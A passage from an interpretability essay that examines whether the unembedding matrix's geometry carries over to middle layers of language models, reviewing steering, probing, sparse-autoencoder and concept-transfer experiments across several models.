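The matrix JᵀHJ is the covariance of the pulled-back rows. Using it instead of H is the same correction as recomputing the covariance in the toy example. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses this matrix for interventions at a middle layer and notes that it reduces to H at the final layer.

Wang and colleagues took the direction q that increases the verb form's score fastest at a layer, then steered along q, H⁻¹q, or (JᵀHJ)⁻¹q. If J is invertible, steering along the last direction produces the same change at the final layer as using the output geometry to steer there.

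They compared the unwanted changes in cases where both methods shifted the verb form by the same amount. In GPT-2 small, the unconverted H caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much unwanted change as JᵀHJ, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-8B, it caused 1.41 to 3.56 times as much. In Llama-3-8B, H achieved only 22 to 37% of the intended shifts, compared with 98 to 100% for JᵀHJ. This left few cases to compare, and the difference in unwanted change was not significant.

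In the two larger models, H⁻¹q was nearly parallel to q at early and middle layers, so the output geometry had hardly any effect. In GPT-2 small, the geometry changed the direction, but H⁻¹q did worse than q at three of the four layers.

This is good evidence that researchers need to convert the geometry before using it earlier in the model. The experiment does not test an inner vocabulary with different units or content, because the verb forms were all ordinary output tokens. H changes with every prediction, whereas the causal inner product uses one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary. The experiment therefore tests the same principle with a different matrix.

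### A failed transfer between languages

The causal inner product did badly in an experiment by Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They took directions for 27 concepts from a model's activations in one language and tried to predict the corresponding directions in another. The simplest method found the rotation that best aligned the two languages. The causal inner product method first whitened each language's vectors, using the covariance of that language's rows in W_U.

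Across 17 models and four pairs of languages, the whitened method beat the simple one 50.3% of the time. A control that used covariance matrices with the same amounts of variance but in random directions beat the simple one 51.0% of the time. The difference was not significant (p = 0.95), so the particular directions in W_U had no measurable effect.

We can conclude little about middle layers from this result because the concept vectors came from the final layer. The method also whitened activations as if they were rows of W_U. In the theory of Park and colleagues, a context direction λ_W is C⁻¹γ_W, so the matching inner product for context vectors is λᵀCλ′. Whitening them therefore means multiplying by C^(1/2), but the experiment multiplied by C^(−1/2). Repeating the experiment with C^(1/2) would be a fairer test.

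This reversal may also explain another of the paper's results. Concept directions from activations lay mostly along directions in which the rows of W_U vary little. On average, capturing half of a concept vector's squared length required the highest-variance directions that together hold 93% of W_U's variance, compared with 76% for a random vector. In contrast, differences between the rows for pairs such as "king" and "queen" lay more than usual along directions in which the rows vary a lot.

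Acharya and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary and the model's reasoning have two different geometries. But multiplying by C⁻¹ would produce this kind of contrast within a single inner product. Suppose the rows have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another. A row difference of (1, 1) then corresponds to a context direction of (0.25, 1), which has 94% of its squared length on the low-variance axis. The theory does not apply exactly here, because the activations came from models reading a word, not about to write it.

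Some of the evidence comes from before the last layer. In three models, the researchers took concept directions from about three quarters of the way through the layers using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's vectors from a small number of learned features. These directions again lay mostly where W_U varies little.

### Names and concepts without a row

Multiplying W_U by J changes the coordinates but not the number of rows, and each row still corresponds to the same token. If the middle layers have a vector for "unhappiness" or "Golden Gate Bridge", it is not one of these rows.

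Some combination of the rows of W_U will usually equal the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, but researchers cannot find out which one from W_U alone. They have to run the model on text about the bridge. The argument against W_U therefore holds for units larger than a token.

Different content is a more complicated case, because a word that the model represents but doesn't output, such as "France", still has a row in W_U. A layer representing "France" at an unexpected moment is no reason to think the relation between "France" and "China" has changed. W_U may describe that relation well, even though it can't show which country the model is representing.

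Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, does not correspond cleanly to any vocabulary item. Averaging the unembedding rows for words of agreement would give a direction for writing those words, which also appear in honest answers to users who are correct. The row for "flattery" helps the model write that word, which a flattering answer would probably avoid. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) gives credibility, refusal and moral valence as further examples.

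### Where researchers find these concepts

Researchers often find concepts of this kind most easily in the middle layers of a model. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues that examined hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Probing and steering both worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Experiments on sentiment and political views also found the strongest effects in middle layers.

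The survey treats whether the unembedding geometry holds inside the model as an open problem. The theory explains why concepts should be linear at the last layer. In experiments, however, the clearest linear structure appears in earlier layers, and several of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer.

Part of the explanation may be that the final vector only has to predict one token, so the model can discard a user's political views by then. Late steering also leaves few layers to turn a general tendency into particular words. We would expect a peak in the middle if the middle layers represent more than the next token, but the peak does not show how the concepts are arranged there, or whether W_U would give the wrong angles between them.

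Henry measured seven concepts at each layer of 35 models, comparing the distance between the average vectors for two contrasting groups of texts with the spread within each group. This separation often peaked at several layers. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation for the order of events in time peaked at layers 4 and 12. Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept in each model, although this figure depends on a detector that counts very small peaks and assigns every layer to a zone.

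The study compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks for 34 combinations of concept and model where the two peaks were separate. Their average cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. A concept's direction at one layer is therefore a poor estimate of its direction at another.

But this does not establish that the model has two representations of the concept. In the toy example, the same token has the direction (1, 0) at the output and (1, 1) in the middle, with a cosine of 0.71. A larger change of coordinates could lower the cosine to 0.12. Henry also leaves open whether there are two representations or one that rotates gradually. It would help decide between them to pull the deep direction back through the intermediate layers and compare it with the shallow one.

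The concept directions were almost at right angles to the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The average cosine was about 0.02 at both depths. This fits the view that such concepts are not just words, but the comparison did not correct for changes of coordinates.

### Do residual connections keep the layers aligned?

One defense of using W_U inside the model is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction. If the correction is small, the layer's token vectors will be nearly the same as the rows of W_U.

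This works for a few layers but becomes less reliable with distance from the output. If one layer has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), pulling A and B back through it gives them a cosine of only 0.10. Multiplying ten such matrices gives the J of the earlier example, and the cosine rises to 0.71. Small corrections in different layers could also cancel instead of adding up like this.

*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) provides evidence for alignment in late layers. Haim and McNamee tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 144 questions such as what month is three months from May. They could change the answer by shifting the vector of the starting month in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and by shifting the vector at the final position towards a different predicted month in the last third.

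They then changed a vector's direction but kept its length. At the final position, this changed the answer in the last third of the layers. At the position of the starting month, it didn't change the answer at any layer. Changing only the length failed everywhere. On Wikipedia text, the angles between vectors for different tokens also began to match the similarity of their predictions only in the late layers.

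Angles matter near the end of the model because the length of the final vector affects only the prediction's confidence, not the ranking of tokens. Haim and McNamee suggest that different layers may need different inner products. They measured plain angles, which a change of coordinates can distort, so their results don't rule out a consistent geometry for concepts in earlier layers. The direction experiment also replaced the whole direction, including any information unrelated to the month, and all the interventions used the same calendar task.

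W_U's coordinates seem to matter somewhat earlier in certain models. Wu and colleagues changed the Python code that Llama-2 wrote by adding a difference between rows of W_U at layer 17. Acharya and colleagues split concept vectors into a part along directions in which the rows of W_U vary a lot and a part along directions in which they vary little, then added each part at four layers between 50 and 87% of the model's depth. In Gemma-2-2B, at one strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the other part. Two Llama models showed a similar difference, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not.

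The *FishBack* results are harder to reconcile with the reply. The penalty for leaving H unconverted was largest in the later layers. If those layers used nearly the same coordinates as the output, J would be close to the identity and converting H would make little difference. The directions from the two methods did become more similar with depth, from a cosine of 0.65 at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B to 0.78 at layer 27. In GPT-2 small, however, the cosine was still only 0.29 at layer 11, next to the output. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for the growing penalty.

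Even a full alignment in the last layers would help only partly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting. Words about introspection stay near the top of the J-lens readings until the final few layers, where the readings switch to the next token. The coordinates of W_U should fit best where the model is mainly preparing output words.

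### Reading concepts at the layer itself

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by taking concept directions from the layer they want to study. The four main methods need different information and cover different concepts.

| Method | What researchers need | Names and abstract concepts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Two contrasting sets of texts | Yes | Includes anything else that differs between the sets |
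| Linear probe | Labelled examples | Yes | May use information that the model ignores |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations and a trained autoencoder | Yes, if it learns a suitable feature | The chosen feature may not match the concept |
| J-lens vector | The model and ordinary text | Only those with a single token | Averages over different uses of a word |

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to take a mean difference. Researchers average a layer's vectors over texts that express the concept, then subtract the average over texts that don't. This works even if the concept has no token. But if the concept is credibility and the credible texts in the data set are also more formal, the direction will mix credibility with formality.

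A probe learns the direction that best separates the labelled examples but, as with W_U, the direction that reads a concept is not necessarily the best one for changing it. *FishBack* makes the corresponding correction at a middle layer by multiplying q by the inverse of JᵀHJ.

A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a concept is absent. In Gemma-2-9B, Acharya and colleagues' probes performed at chance on 25 of 27 concepts, probably because of how the model scales its vectors. Sparse autoencoder features from the same model still responded differently to the two words in each pair.

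Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody specified in advance. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that made the model write about the bridge when strengthened. This shows that a name without its own row in W_U can have a usable direction inside a model. Matching features to concepts is less reliable. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature was the best match for five of the 27 concepts, which suggests that it did not represent any of them specifically.

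J-lens vectors are the closest replacement for the rows of W_U, since there is one for each of the same tokens, in the coordinates of a chosen layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how these vectors are arranged in language and vision models and finds approximately the same arrangement up to a rotation. A rotation preserves Euclidean angles, which an arbitrary change of coordinates would not, so the algebra above doesn't fully explain the match. The comparison still covers only the layers' effects on output tokens, so it can't show whether the models similarly arrange concepts that have no such effects.

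All four methods produce directions, but none determines how to measure the angles between them. The ordinary dot product is as arbitrary in a middle layer as it is in W_U. JᵀHJ measures a direction by how much a change along it affects the next prediction, so a direction that affects only later words has zero length. This could include the direction for a rhyme that the model has planned for the end of the line.

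The experiments above also omit the most direct comparison, which would be to estimate directions for many concepts from text at every layer, measure the angles between them with a covariance suited to that layer, and check how well those angles match the ones in W_U. Shuffling the rows of W_U would give the agreement expected by chance. Including multi-token names would test whether the middle layers place them among related single-token words or arrange them differently.
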